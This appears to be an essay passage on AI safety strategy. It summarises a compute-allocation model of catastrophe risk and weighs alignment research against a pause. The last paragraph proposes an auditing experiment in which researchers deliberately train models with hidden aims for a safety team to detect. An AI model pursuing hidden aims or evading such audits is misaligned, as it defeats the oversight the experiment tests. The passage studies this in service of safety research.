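A developer might be able to gain much of the benefit without slowing capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the risk to 51%. A 25% risk falls to 14%. Among the allocation rules Gan tested, those that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

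But the model assumes that safety research produces knowledge that makes later AI less dangerous, and people who prioritize restraint doubt that this can happen fast enough. Even in the model, the more dangerous case still has about an even chance of catastrophe, which many people would consider a good reason to stop. If those who doubt alignment research are right, a pause would also have to last much longer than the few years that seem achievable, or the same danger would return when it ended.

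Experiments could narrow this disagreement. Researchers could give a safety team ten times as much compute, have a separate team secretly train models with unfamiliar kinds of hidden aims, and measure how many of those aims the safety team finds. Finding most of them, even as models become more capable, would strengthen the case for more alignment research. If the extra compute improves only the team's scores on known failures, the case for restraint becomes stronger.
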